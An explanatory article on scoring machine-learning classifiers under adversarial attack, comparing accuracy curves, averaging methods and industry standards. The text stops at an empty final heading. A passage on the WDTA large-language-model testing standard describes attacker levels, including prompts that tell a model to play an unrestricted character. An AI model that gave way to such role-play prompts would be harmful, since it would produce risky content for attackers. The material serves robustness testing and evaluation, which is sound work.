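# Averaging accuracy over attack strength in machine-learning security testing

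## Attack strength, robust accuracy and the accuracy curve

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. A machine-learning classifier learns to sort them from labelled examples, and its accuracy is the share of new test inputs that it labels correctly. This figure applies when nobody is trying to fool the program. An attacker who can alter the inputs will lower the accuracy, and will lower it further if allowed to alter them more. Security testers therefore measure accuracy at several attack strengths, meaning how much they let the attacker alter the inputs, and get a falling curve. People who want to compare classifiers or set a pass mark often prefer a single number. One option is an averaged score, which is the average height of the curve at a few chosen strengths, called sample points.

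The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines them as inputs that an adversary designs specifically to make a machine-learning system produce wrong outputs. Spammers were using them early on, misspelling the words that filters look for and padding their messages with harmless ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, dates the first research on such tricks to 2004. The subject became widely known only in 2014, when other researchers showed that changes too small to see could make deep neural networks mislabel photographs.

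### The threat model

A figure for accuracy under attack means little unless the tester specifies a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Some attackers are content with any wrong label, while others need a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and has no interest in the opposite mistake. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot see inside it and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle they take from cryptography, where designers keep the keys secret but treat the method as public.

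Attack strength is how much the attacker is allowed to do. It can be the size of the change to an input, the number of queries to the classifier, or the amount of computation. For an attacker who tampers with training data, it can be the share of that data the attacker controls. Most of the literature on averaging concerns the size of changes to test inputs, and the symbol ε (epsilon) stands for the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Some limit is necessary because an attacker without one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer.

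### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. Each pixel usually has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which researchers commonly divide by 255 to scale to between 0 and 1. A change to the image is a list of differences, and a norm is a rule for turning that list into a single number that measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm (pronounced "ell-infinity") is the size of the largest difference. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, as in the formula for the straight-line distance between two points.

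For example, under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of ε = 8/255 allows the attacker to change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. When colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 0.031.

Budgets under different norms are not comparable, so an accuracy reported at ε = 0.5 is incomplete without the norm. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs, each with 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reference budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single colour value by 127 of its 255 steps, or every value by a little over 2 steps. Changing every value by 8 steps, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74,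 more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

Norms are also a crude approximation of what real attackers do. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited". Altered malware, they note, must still do its damage, however many bytes differ. They still defend norms because the definition is exact enough to work with, and because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. But a high score under ℓ∞ is no evidence that a classifier can cope with other kinds of change, such as a rotated photograph.

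### Minimal distance and the curve

Consider one test input x whose correct label the tester knows. Its minimal distance, ρ(x), is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on it. If the classifier already errs on the unaltered input, ρ(x) is zero. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

R(ε) = the share of test inputs with ρ(x) greater than ε.

If ρ(x) is above ε, no change of size ε or less will make the classifier get x wrong, so R(ε) is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under any attack within the budget. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. Scionis and colleagues define the curve in the same way, but they use ρ for the curve rather than the distance.

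The accuracy curve plots R(ε) for every ε from zero upwards, and it can never rise. An attacker with budget 8/255 can make every change open to an attacker with budget 4/255, so any input that can be attacked successfully at the smaller budget can also be attacked successfully at the larger one. With a finite test set, the curve is a staircase. It stays level until ε reaches some input's minimal distance, then drops by that input's share of the total. On a test set of 1,000 images, the size that Scionis and colleagues use, each input accounts for a tenth of a percentage point.

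Accuracy is still well defined at the high-strength end of the curve, but a low value there is hardly a fault of the classifier. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, no classifier can then do better than guess. Most CIFAR-10 images are already unrecognisable to people at a budget of about 0.2.

### Where the curve comes from

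The curve grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detection. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) proposed that designers simulate attacks before putting a classifier to use, and repeat the test with looser limits on the attacker each time. (The 2017 date is the preprint's; an IEEE journal published the article in April 2014.) Their main example compared eight spam filters, built with two methods of fitting a linear classifier and four vocabulary sizes, and trained and tested on 10,000 emails each. The simulated attacker knew the filters' internal weights and could insert or disguise up to a set number of words in each spam message. Without an attack the eight filters performed almost alike, so a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack they declined at very different rates, and a logistic-regression filter with a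 20,000-word vocabulary did best at every strength. All eight reached zero once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words.

Their vertical axis showed the area under the filter's ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, not accuracy. The ROC curve plots spam caught against legitimate mail wrongly blocked. The area under it sums over the filter's possible settings at one attack strength, whereas the area under an accuracy curve sums over attack strengths. Their horizontal axis varied too. In an intrusion-detection example, it was the share of training data that was poisoned, from none to half. The setting that looked slightly better without an attack did worse than the alternative when attackers controlled only about 1% of the data.

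Biggio and Roli later called such plots "security evaluation curves". Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer then formally defined the curve for changes to test inputs in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). They wanted an analysis that didn't depend on any one budget or norm, since they considered both choices "somewhat arbitrary". They plotted error instead of accuracy, so their robustness curve is 1 − R(ε) and rises where the accuracy curve falls. They also defined a margin curve, which counts every input on which a small change alters the answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. The margin curve starts at zero even for a poor classifier, so it is not an error rate.

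Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, switching between ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute differences), ℓ2 and ℓ∞ only stretches or compresses the curve along the horizontal axis. When the decision boundary is curved, switching norms can also change the curve's shape. In one of their constructions, all the inputs lie at the same ℓ2 distance from a parabolic decision boundary, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from zero error to total error at a single budget, while the other two curves rise in several steps.

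Others used the curve for comparison. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used accuracy-against-budget curves to test 15 attacks and 16 defences, because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect how an attack or defence behaves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argued that measures taken at a single point miss properties of a classifier that are needed for a reliable comparison. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the curve to grade attacks, treating a smaller area under it as a sign of a more effective attack.

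### Two ways to measure it

Testers cannot read ρ(x) directly from a neural network, so they have to search for damaging changes. There are two common ways to do this.

A fixed-budget attack looks for a change to the input, no larger than a given ε, that causes an error. A standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the classifier's error most and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. One run over the test set yields one point of the curve, so the tester repeats the run for each further value of ε. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, also works at one budget at a time. To reconstruct its curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Because the curve cannot rise as ε grows, its true height between two neighbouring budgets lies between its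 heights at those budgets, but it may not follow the straight line.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each input, without a preset budget, and returns the size of that change. The tester sorts these sizes once to get the whole curve, whose height at any ε is the share of inputs with a size above ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method because it is computationally efficient. They add that a tester with a fixed-budget attack can use binary search to find each input's critical budget, which is better than running the attack separately for every point on the curve. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a simpler compromise, which is to run a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and keep the smallest successful change for each input.

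Separate fixed-budget runs can produce a measured accuracy curve that rises at some point, although the true curve never rises as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. A curve built from sorted distances falls by construction, however badly the search went, so this check cannot reveal a flawed attack. Another of their checks, which works for both methods, is to extend the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input. If the attack still fails on some inputs when there is no limit on how much it can change them, it is not working properly.

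### Upper and lower bounds

An attack can miss a successful change to an input even when one exists. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful change that an attack has found on input x. The true minimal distance ρ(x) is at most d(x). The share of inputs with d(x) above ε is therefore at least R(ε), so any accuracy curve measured by attack is an upper bound on the true curve. More searching can lower the measured curve but cannot raise it, as long as the tester keeps the best change found so far. In some cases the search is exact, as with the linear spam filters of Biggio and colleagues, where the best attack flips the most heavily weighted words first.

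A measured accuracy curve can look healthy and still lie far above the true one. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, reports accuracy against PGD of 76.13% at 2/255, 74.66% at 4/255, 68.25% at 8/255, 62.96% at 16/255 and 58.62% at 20/255, all under ℓ∞. Accuracy falls smoothly as the attack gets stronger, as it should, but the simulated attacker did not know about the defence. The paper labels these results an upper bound and refers readers to stricter tests. Carlini and colleagues are more critical and consider evaluation against attackers unaware of the defence to be of very limited use.

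Mathematical proofs give a lower bound on the curve. If someone can prove that no change up to size ε makes the classifier err on x, then ρ(x) exceeds ε, so the share of inputs with such a proof is at most R(ε). Suppose that at some budget an attack leaves 55% of inputs correctly classified and proofs cover 40%. The true robust accuracy is then between 40% and 55%. Carlini and colleagues also caution that proofs hold only for the specific inputs examined and guarantee nothing about other inputs.

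### Three kinds of average

"Average accuracy under attack" can refer to an average over inputs, over attack methods or over attack strengths. All three can be computed from the invented results below, which cover two minimum-norm attacks, A and B, on five test inputs. Each entry is the ℓ∞ size of the smallest successful change, in units of 1/255. The classifier gets input 1 wrong without any attack.

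| Test input | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 |

Under attack A with a budget of 8/255, inputs 4 and 5 survive because A needed more than 8 steps to break them. Measured robust accuracy is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40%. Like every accuracy figure, this is an average over inputs, with each success or failure given equal weight.

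At the same budget of 8/255, only input 5 is still classified correctly under attack B. Accuracy under B is therefore 20%, and the average over attack methods is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30%.

An average over attack strengths uses A alone and varies the budget. Accuracy is 80% at 2/255, 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, so the mean is 60%. Only this last operation averages the accuracy curve, here using three equally weighted sample points. The same classifier has now scored 40%, 30% and 60% on the same five inputs, and a careless test report could give any of these figures under the same name.

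Averaging over methods can also overstate robustness, because an attacker can try several methods on the same input. At 4/255, attacks A and B each fail on three of the five inputs, so the mean over methods is 60%. But A breaks input 2 and B breaks input 3, so an attacker who tries both leaves only inputs 4 and 5 unbroken, or 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to count input by input across all the attacks they ran, instead of reporting each attack's overall rate. A tester can then average that count over strengths. The shares of inputs that survive both attacks are 80%, 40% and 20% at the three budgets, which gives a mean of about 47%, compared with 60% for attack A alone.

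## What the standards prescribe

In a technical standard, experts from companies, universities and public bodies set down an agreed way of doing something, such as running a test. Following one is usually voluntary, though a law or contract can make it compulsory. Five standards, drafts and technical reports from 2023 to 2025 give instructions for scoring machine-learning systems under attack. Two use averages, but none has a scoring rule that averages accuracy over attack strengths.

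In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a standard lists a metric that testers "should" report, a tester can leave it out and still comply.

### An average over attack methods

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gives the fullest scoring rules in its *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (IEEE 3129-2023). It approved the standard on 15 February 2023 and published it on 2 June. The standard applies to online image-recognition services, such as face recognition, that customers reach through a programming interface. Testers submit altered images and read the answers, as a black-box attacker would. The alterations include adversarial attacks and "common corruptions", meaning noise, blur, fog, compression and similar changes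 that can happen without an attacker.

Testing starts with a plan. The requester, who wants the test, and the tester, who carries it out, settle which images, attacks and corruptions to use, and the settings for each. The tester then runs every attack on every image. Write c(i, j) = 1 if the service still labels image i correctly under attack j, and 0 if it does not. With M images and K attacks, IEEE's figures are:

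accuracy under attack j = (c(1, j) + c(2, j) + … + c(M, j)) / M

average over attacks = the sum of the K accuracies / K

worst case = the share of images for which c(i, 1) × c(i, 2) × … × c(i, K) = 1

The product equals 1 only if every factor does, so the last figure is the input-by-input count that Carlini and colleagues ask for.

IEEE lists both figures among the metrics that testers should use, but requires neither. It says the worst-case calculation for corruptions "may be useful". The only figures testers must calculate are for attacks that query the service repeatedly. For these, the tester sets a maximum number of queries, stops as soon as the service makes an error, and calculates the success rate and the average number of queries.

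The average over attacks depends heavily on which attacks are on the list. An annex names 12 attacks that testers craft on a substitute model and 16 that query the service, but the requester and the tester make the final choice. Some of the attacks are closely related. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in a single step, the basic iterative method repeats that step, and PGD is a noisy version of the iterative method. A tester who includes all three counts one family of attacks three times. Adding a weak attack raises the average accuracy but cannot raise the worst-case accuracy. The annex also mixes attacks that limit the change under different norms with one that moves pixels instead of altering their values, so a single average over the list combines results that have no common unit of strength.

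IEEE recommends fixing a bound on attack strength, measured as the size of the change, before the attacks begin, but it prescribes neither a value nor a norm. Testing at a single bound gives one point on each attack's curve of accuracy against strength.

For corruptions, testers should go further and evaluate the service at different severities, because severity has a large effect on accuracy. The requester and the tester must negotiate which severities to use. This produces an accuracy figure for each severity, but there is no rule for combining them. The formulas have one index for the image and another for the attack or corruption, but none for the severity.

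A tester could report each severity separately, or could enter "fog at severity 2" and "fog at severity 4" as two different corruptions, so that the ordinary average would include an average over strength. IEEE neither asks for this nor forbids it. A tester could do the same with attacks. In the earlier invented example, attack A left 60% accuracy at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, so entering it once at each strength would give an average of 50%, while the worst case would stay at 40%.

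Negotiating the severities makes sense when the two parties have different interests, for example when a customer wants to know whether a service is good enough to buy. However, IEEE also allows a service's provider to both request the test and carry it out, in which case the provider chooses the severities alone. As a safeguard, the test report must give the settings for every attack and corruption and the steps of each test, so readers can see which strengths were chosen. They still cannot compare the scores of two services tested at different settings, even if both tests complied with the standard.

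For services that return several labels with a confidence for each, the parties also have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. In one of IEEE's examples, the service labels a picture of baseball "ball games" with 60% confidence and "running" with 40%. The answer is correct if the parties look only at the top label, but wrong if they require at least 65% confidence.

IEEE recommends at least 10,000 clean images. If these are a random sample, the 95% margin of error on any accuracy figure is at most about one percentage point. The choice of attacks and severities can easily change the score by more than that.

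### One strength and a threshold

The international draft covers attacks much more briefly. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3), dated 8 December 2025, is a draft international standard (DIS) from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as under development, at the stage "close of voting". This third part of the series covers statistical methods, while Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof.

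Under the two-sentence subclause on measuring adversarial robustness, testers can compute the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", with attacks such as the fast gradient sign method or PGD. In the notation of the accuracy curve, this is 1 − R(ε) at a single budget ε. The verb is "can", so even this one figure is optional. The subclause doesn't specify a norm, a budget or a minimum number of inputs. It also doesn't rank the attacks it names, although a tester who uses only a single-step attack will probably find fewer errors than one who uses PGD, and will report a better result.

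ISO/IEC is stricter about thresholds. The organisation responsible for the system must document its robustness objectives at the start, and should describe and justify the type and intensity of the changes the system has to withstand. It must also set thresholds before the assessment. If it has no threshold at the outset, it must define one during development, taking the system's measured baseline performance into account. This gives the organisation some room to choose a threshold that the system is already likely to meet.

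The draft describes several measures that use such thresholds. One is the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions, and adversarial testing is among the examples. For an attack with budget ε, the system passes if

R(0) − R(ε) < t,

where t is the threshold. A rule of this kind can favour the worse classifier. Suppose the threshold is 10 percentage points. A classifier that falls from 95% to 83% fails, while one that falls from 70% to 62% passes, although the first is more accurate both with and without the attack.

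Another measure, the share of individual tests that the system fails, avoids this problem. The misclassification rate at a fixed budget is an example. A third measure estimates the probability that the system will violate a robustness requirement, often by averaging over randomly sampled changes. A low probability of failure under random sampling is weak evidence of security, because an attacker searches for the rare changes that cause failures.

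ISO/IEC also gives an example that resembles an accuracy curve. A tester can evaluate stability, meaning whether the output stays the same, by injecting random noise of increasing magnitude. The example gives no formula for combining the results at each magnitude into a score.

The standard's rules for different conditions of use discourage averaging. Testers must compare robustness in each part of the system's domain, the range of inputs it is meant to handle, with the threshold for that part. They must also consider each kind of change separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. A speech recogniser that failed its threshold on background speech could not make up for it by coping very well with a poor microphone, although in an average the good result would offset the bad one.

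The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also compares performance with and without an attack in its February 2025 guidance document, *Methods for Testing and Specification (MTS); AI Testing* (ETSI TR 103 910). For adversarial robustness, ETSI advises generating adversarial examples and measuring how accuracy or loss changes compared with clean data. Loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, can rise even when the classifier's answer stays the same, so the two measures may indicate different amounts of harm from the same attack.

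ETSI suggests that a tester can justify calling a system robust if its results remain correct "within a tolerance range" under attack. It does not say how wide the range should be, and its advice on assessing robustness lists no attack strengths. In an annex on evasion (fooling a model with altered inputs), ETSI suggests comparing the model's responses to similar or slightly altered inputs, but the tester has to decide what counts as "slightly".

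### Distances instead of accuracies

An earlier ETSI report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (ETSI TR 104 066, July 2024), deals with attack strength, the horizontal axis of the accuracy curve. Among other things, it covers when a tester may stop testing. Software testers often stop once their tests have exercised enough of the program. For neural networks, the equivalent measure is the share of artificial neurons that the test inputs activate. ETSI warns that this kind of coverage is not enough when developers use the adversarial examples they find to train a more robust network. It proposes measuring robustness directly, against a goal that the tester sets before testing.

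One of its measures is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

size of the change in output ≤ L × size of the change in input

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is 10, for instance, changing an input by 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.1. A smaller constant generally indicates a more robust network. A related measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change must be before it can alter the classification of a given input. It does not depend on a particular attack.

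ETSI then defines local adversarial robustness as the size of change below which the classification of one input stays the same. For a correctly classified input, this is the minimal distance ρ(x). The test measures the attack strength, so nobody has to choose it in advance, but someone still has to decide how large a distance is good enough.

ETSI extends robustness from one input to the whole network by defining global adversarial robustness. Under this definition, the output for any input may change by no more than a set amount when the input changes by no more than a set distance. Unlike with an average, a single input that breaks this rule is enough for the network to fail. ETSI cautions that the calculation can be infeasible for large networks, and that finding the global Lipschitz constant can also require too much computation.

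### A weighted mean over what the attacker knows

The closest thing to an averaged score comes from a standard for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) published *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* in April 2024 as AI-STR-02. The lead authors all worked for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

A language model has no fixed list of correct labels, so WDTA uses two other measures. The attack success rate is the percentage of responses that contain risky content. The decline rate is the percentage of test prompts that the model refuses to answer. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also respond harmlessly to a dangerous request, for example by explaining why it is illegal.

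WDTA sorts attacks into four levels according to what the attacker knows:

- Level 1 attackers use ordinary questions, varied automatically.
- Level 2 attackers know general tricks, such as telling the model to play a character without restrictions.
- Level 3 attackers can converse with the model and refine their prompts in response to its replies, or can borrow prompts that worked on another model.
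- Level 4 attackers have the model's internal parameters.

The "Overall metric" is a weighted mean of the success rates at the four levels:

R = P1 × R1 + P2 × R2 + P3 × R3 + P4 × R4,

where the weights P1 to P4 add up to 100% and reflect how likely each kind of attack is. The final score S is 100% minus R. A score up to 60 is "normal", 60 to 80 is "qualified", 80 to 90 is "good" and anything higher is "outstanding".

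The Overall metric is an average over threat models, although its formula has the same form as an average over attack strengths. WDTA refers to "levels of attack intensity", but the levels describe the attacker's knowledge, which is part of the threat model. A level 3 attacker may try ten versions of a prompt or ten thousand, although the second attack is much stronger by number of queries.

The choice of weights can change a model's rating. As examples, WDTA suggests weights of 40%, 40%, 20% and 0% for levels 1 to 4 if the model's parameters are secret, and 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% if they are public. Suppose that attacks succeed 1%, 5%, 20% and 90% of the time at the four levels. With the weights for a secret model, R is 6.4% and the score is 93.6, or "outstanding". With the weights for a public model, R is 13.4% and the score is 86.6, or "good". Leaving out level 4 is reasonable as long as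 the parameters stay secret, but the score would no longer apply if they leaked.

With the weights for a public model, failures at level 4 can lower the score by at most 10 points. A model that fails against every white-box attack and resists all others would score 90, on the border between "good" and "outstanding". The weighted mean may be a fair estimate of how often attacks succeed overall, if the weights match the real mix of attackers. But it is a poor measure of resistance to the most capable attackers, and WDTA's scoring formula includes no worst-case figure that would show this weakness.

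The score also excludes the Decline Rate, so a model that refuses every prompt scores 100 because it produces no risky content. WDTA leaves false alarms out of its method because it does not require the model to tell an attack from an ordinary question.

The test set must contain at least 1,000 prompts, including 450 each for levels 1 and 2 and at least 100 each for level 3 and, where it applies, level 4. For a 10% success rate measured on 1,000 prompts, WDTA gives a 95% margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, while the usual two-sided formula gives about 1.9. With only 100 prompts, the two-sided formula gives almost 6 points, so the success rates for the most capable attackers are the least precise.

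### Attack effort and graded samples

The guidance for HEART, a library of tools for attacking image classifiers and object detectors, comes closer to recommending an accuracy curve. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics* advises testers to evaluate performance "as a function of attack effort", such as the size of the change or the number of queries. For image classifiers the main measure is accuracy, so following this advice produces an accuracy curve. For object detectors it is mean average precision, which averages over kinds of object and detection settings, not attack strength.

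China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued the national standard *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (GB/T 42888-2023) on 6 August 2023. It took effect on 1 March 2024 as a recommended standard. It covers algorithms from design to retirement, and its annexes deal with recommendation services, such as those that choose which posts or products to show. Its scope statement and table of contents mention no robustness metric or attack strengths, so they don't show whether its assessment methods average accuracy over attack strengths.

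Chinese industry associations also publish standards, such as the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), which took effect on 29 December. According to the association's drafting note (2025), the standard has a chapter on methods for testing adversarial attacks, and the drafters kept it consistent with the national standard.

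Another group standard concerns systems that screen images for prohibited content. The China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry's *Robustness evaluation specification for artificial intelligence systems for content security detection* (2023) has a chapter on sorting test samples into grades. If the grades correspond to attack strengths, the results would give accuracy at several strengths. It is unclear from the chapter's title whether the grades correspond to strengths, or whether testers average across them.

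### The documents compared

None of the scoring rules from IEEE, ISO/IEC, ETSI or WDTA prescribes averaging over attack strengths. IEEE recommends averaging over attack methods, and WDTA averages over levels of attacker knowledge. The ISO/IEC draft suggests a single strength, while the two ETSI reports leave any choice of strengths to the tester. HEART's guidance calls for results across a range of strengths. A tester who averages over strengths may still be following IEEE's rules, but cannot cite them to justify the average or the choice of strengths.

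| Document | Status | What it measures or averages | Who picks the strengths | Worst-case figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3129-2023 | Standard, published June 2023 | Average over attack methods or corruptions; no rule for combining severities | Requester and tester, by agreement | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft of December 2025, still unpublished in June 2026 | Misclassification rate at one fixed maximum change | The organisation responsible for the system | Not required; each part of the domain has its own threshold |
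| ETSI TR 103 910 | Technical report, February 2025 | Change in accuracy or loss under attack | Left open | None among its measures of adversarial robustness |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Technical report, July 2024 | Distances and sensitivity to change | Nobody for measured distances; the tester sets the goal | Global robustness must hold for every input |
| WDTA AI-STR-02 | Standard, April 2024 | Weighted mean over four levels of attacker knowledge | No strengths in the formula; example weights for the levels | None in the scoring formula |
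| HEART Library | Software guidance | Performance as a function of attack effort | Left open | None in its advice on attack effort |

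## Why reduce a curve to one number

A tester who averages accuracy over attack strengths cannot point to a rule in IEEE's standard or the ISO/IEC draft that calls for it, so the average needs another justification. The case for it has four premises:

1. No single perturbation budget is right for every use of a classifier.
2. A result at one budget can give a misleading picture of the classifier at other budgets.
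3. People need a single number to rank products or set a pass mark.
4. An average uses every measurement the tester has made.

The conclusion is that testers should measure robust accuracy at several budgets and report the mean. Good evidence supports the claims about budgets, but the researchers who gathered it recommended publishing the whole accuracy curve rather than averaging it.

### No single budget suits every use

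A budget that is reasonable for one kind of image can be impossible to withstand for another. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between inputs from different classes in six data sets. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the closest pair differs by 0.88 under ℓ∞ on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 (about 18/255) in a collection of German traffic signs. Risse and colleagues conclude that a classifier can reasonably be expected to withstand a budget of 0.3 on the digits but not on the signs.

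The limit for traffic signs is half of 0.07. With a budget of 0.035, about 9/255, an attacker can turn either sign in the closest pair into the same halfway image. Whatever label the classifier gives that image will be wrong for one of the two. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is therefore almost the largest at which a perfect score on the signs is possible.

Someone who buys a classifier for one purpose, and knows how much an attacker could change, can test it at that budget alone. The ISO/IEC draft asks organisations to justify such a choice. But a developer who releases a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, and a buyer may know little about the likely attackers. Testing at several budgets makes sense for both.

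Averaging still requires the tester to choose several budgets and a weight for each, and a badly chosen budget can distort the result. For example, if a test on traffic signs included a budget of 0.3, the average would include a figure that is of very little use in judging the classifier.

### Results at one budget can mislead

Risse and colleagues tested this in 2020 on five publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers, all small neural networks with the same design but different training. One had standard training, and another had adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. A third used a "robust loss", a training objective that penalises errors under attack. The last two used methods that push the decision boundary away from the training images. One of these also used adversarial training, and the other aimed at robustness under several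 norms at once.

The table gives their robust accuracy under ℓ∞, converted from the error rates that Risse and colleagues report.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin method with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin method for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

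Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Its curve falls below those of the robust-loss classifier and the first margin method between 1/255 and 4/255, and below that of the second margin method between 4/255 and 8/255. The last crossing is not very convincing, because the two methods differ by only one percentage point at 8/255. The crossing with the robust-loss classifier is much clearer, because adversarial training leads by 5 points at 1/255 but trails by 11 at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255.

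All three budgets were in common use, so a researcher could have chosen any of them without arousing suspicion. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, five gave results for a few, and five examined a wide range.

Risse and colleagues also proved that two curves can cross any finite number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, they showed how to construct a data set and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more accurate at every budget on one list and less accurate at every budget on the other. In the proof, all the inputs lie on a line. The first classifier's decision boundary is close to the inputs of one class, and the second's is close to the inputs of the other. Moving the inputs of one class therefore changes only one of the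 two curves over the relevant budgets, so the drops in each curve can be placed wherever they are needed.

This result also applies to averages. If all the sample points are on the first list, the first classifier will have the better average even though it does worse at every budget on the second list. The data in the proof are artificial, and real curves probably cross much less often. Still, Risse and colleagues recommended robustness curves, not averages, as the standard tool for comparing classifiers. They also asked researchers who single out a budget to choose it with the data set in mind.

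A year earlier, Dong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They compared two defences trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 8/255. One was adversarial training with PGD, and the other was TRADES, a method designed to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness. TRADES was less accurate on unaltered images, at 84.9% against 87.3%. Under white-box attacks, it was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). The two curves therefore cross at least twice, once below 0.05 and once between 0.05 and 0.15.

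The crossing at the larger budget, above 0.05, is outside the usual range of tests. According to Risse and colleagues, papers typically test CIFAR-10 at no more than 10/255 (about 0.04). The crossing at the smaller budget matters more, because most of the images a classifier receives may be unaltered. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of the defences could also change with the number of attack steps. They "strongly advise" researchers to use curves as their main measure.

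Critics can reasonably object to many of these comparisons if the aim is to find the best training method. Developers train a defence for a particular budget, and Risse and colleagues tested some classifiers well beyond theirs. Their CIFAR-10 model that combined the margin method with adversarial training, for example, was optimised for 2/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists testing outside the training threat model among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark. But someone choosing a classifier to use needs to know how accurate it will be under the attacks it faces, whatever budget it was trained for.

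The evidence from 2020 has other weaknesses. The networks were small, and Risse and colleagues measured these curves with a single attack, PGD, at a software library's default settings. A stronger attack might have lowered some curves more than others. But more recent classifiers show the same pattern. In RobustBench's list of downloadable models, Croce and colleagues report that the top CIFAR-10 entry has an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% at 8/255. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% and 69.71%. It leads by 1.5 points without an attack and trails by 4 points at 8/255, so the two measured curves must cross in between.

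### Rankings and pass marks need a number

A classifier whose curve is above another's at every budget ranks higher on any reasonable measure, so an average is only needed when the curves cross. The ranking then depends on how much weight each budget gets, and a single score hides that judgement in its formula.

Perhaps nobody has to make the judgement in advance. RobustBench shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy in separate columns, so readers can choose between its top entry and MixedNUTS according to how often they expect an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines how much clean accuracy defended classifiers lose compared with undefended ones. Bunzel keeps this loss separate from the gain in robustness because he considers the trade-off "inherently two-dimensional".

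A buyer can set a pass mark without reducing the curve to one number. For example, they could require at least 60% accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, and reject any classifier that misses either target. This rule is as easy to apply as a threshold on the average, and a good result at the smaller budget cannot make up for a bad one at the larger budget.

Still, some decisions need a complete ranking. A public body awarding one contract among ten bidders must be able to choose between bidders whose curves cross. If it fixes the weights before seeing the results, it cannot adjust them to favour a particular bidder. This is a good reason to agree on a formula in advance, but the formula need not be an average. Accuracy at one budget is also a single number, as is the median of the minimal distances, which Dong and colleagues reported as one of the older measures.

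### An average uses every measurement

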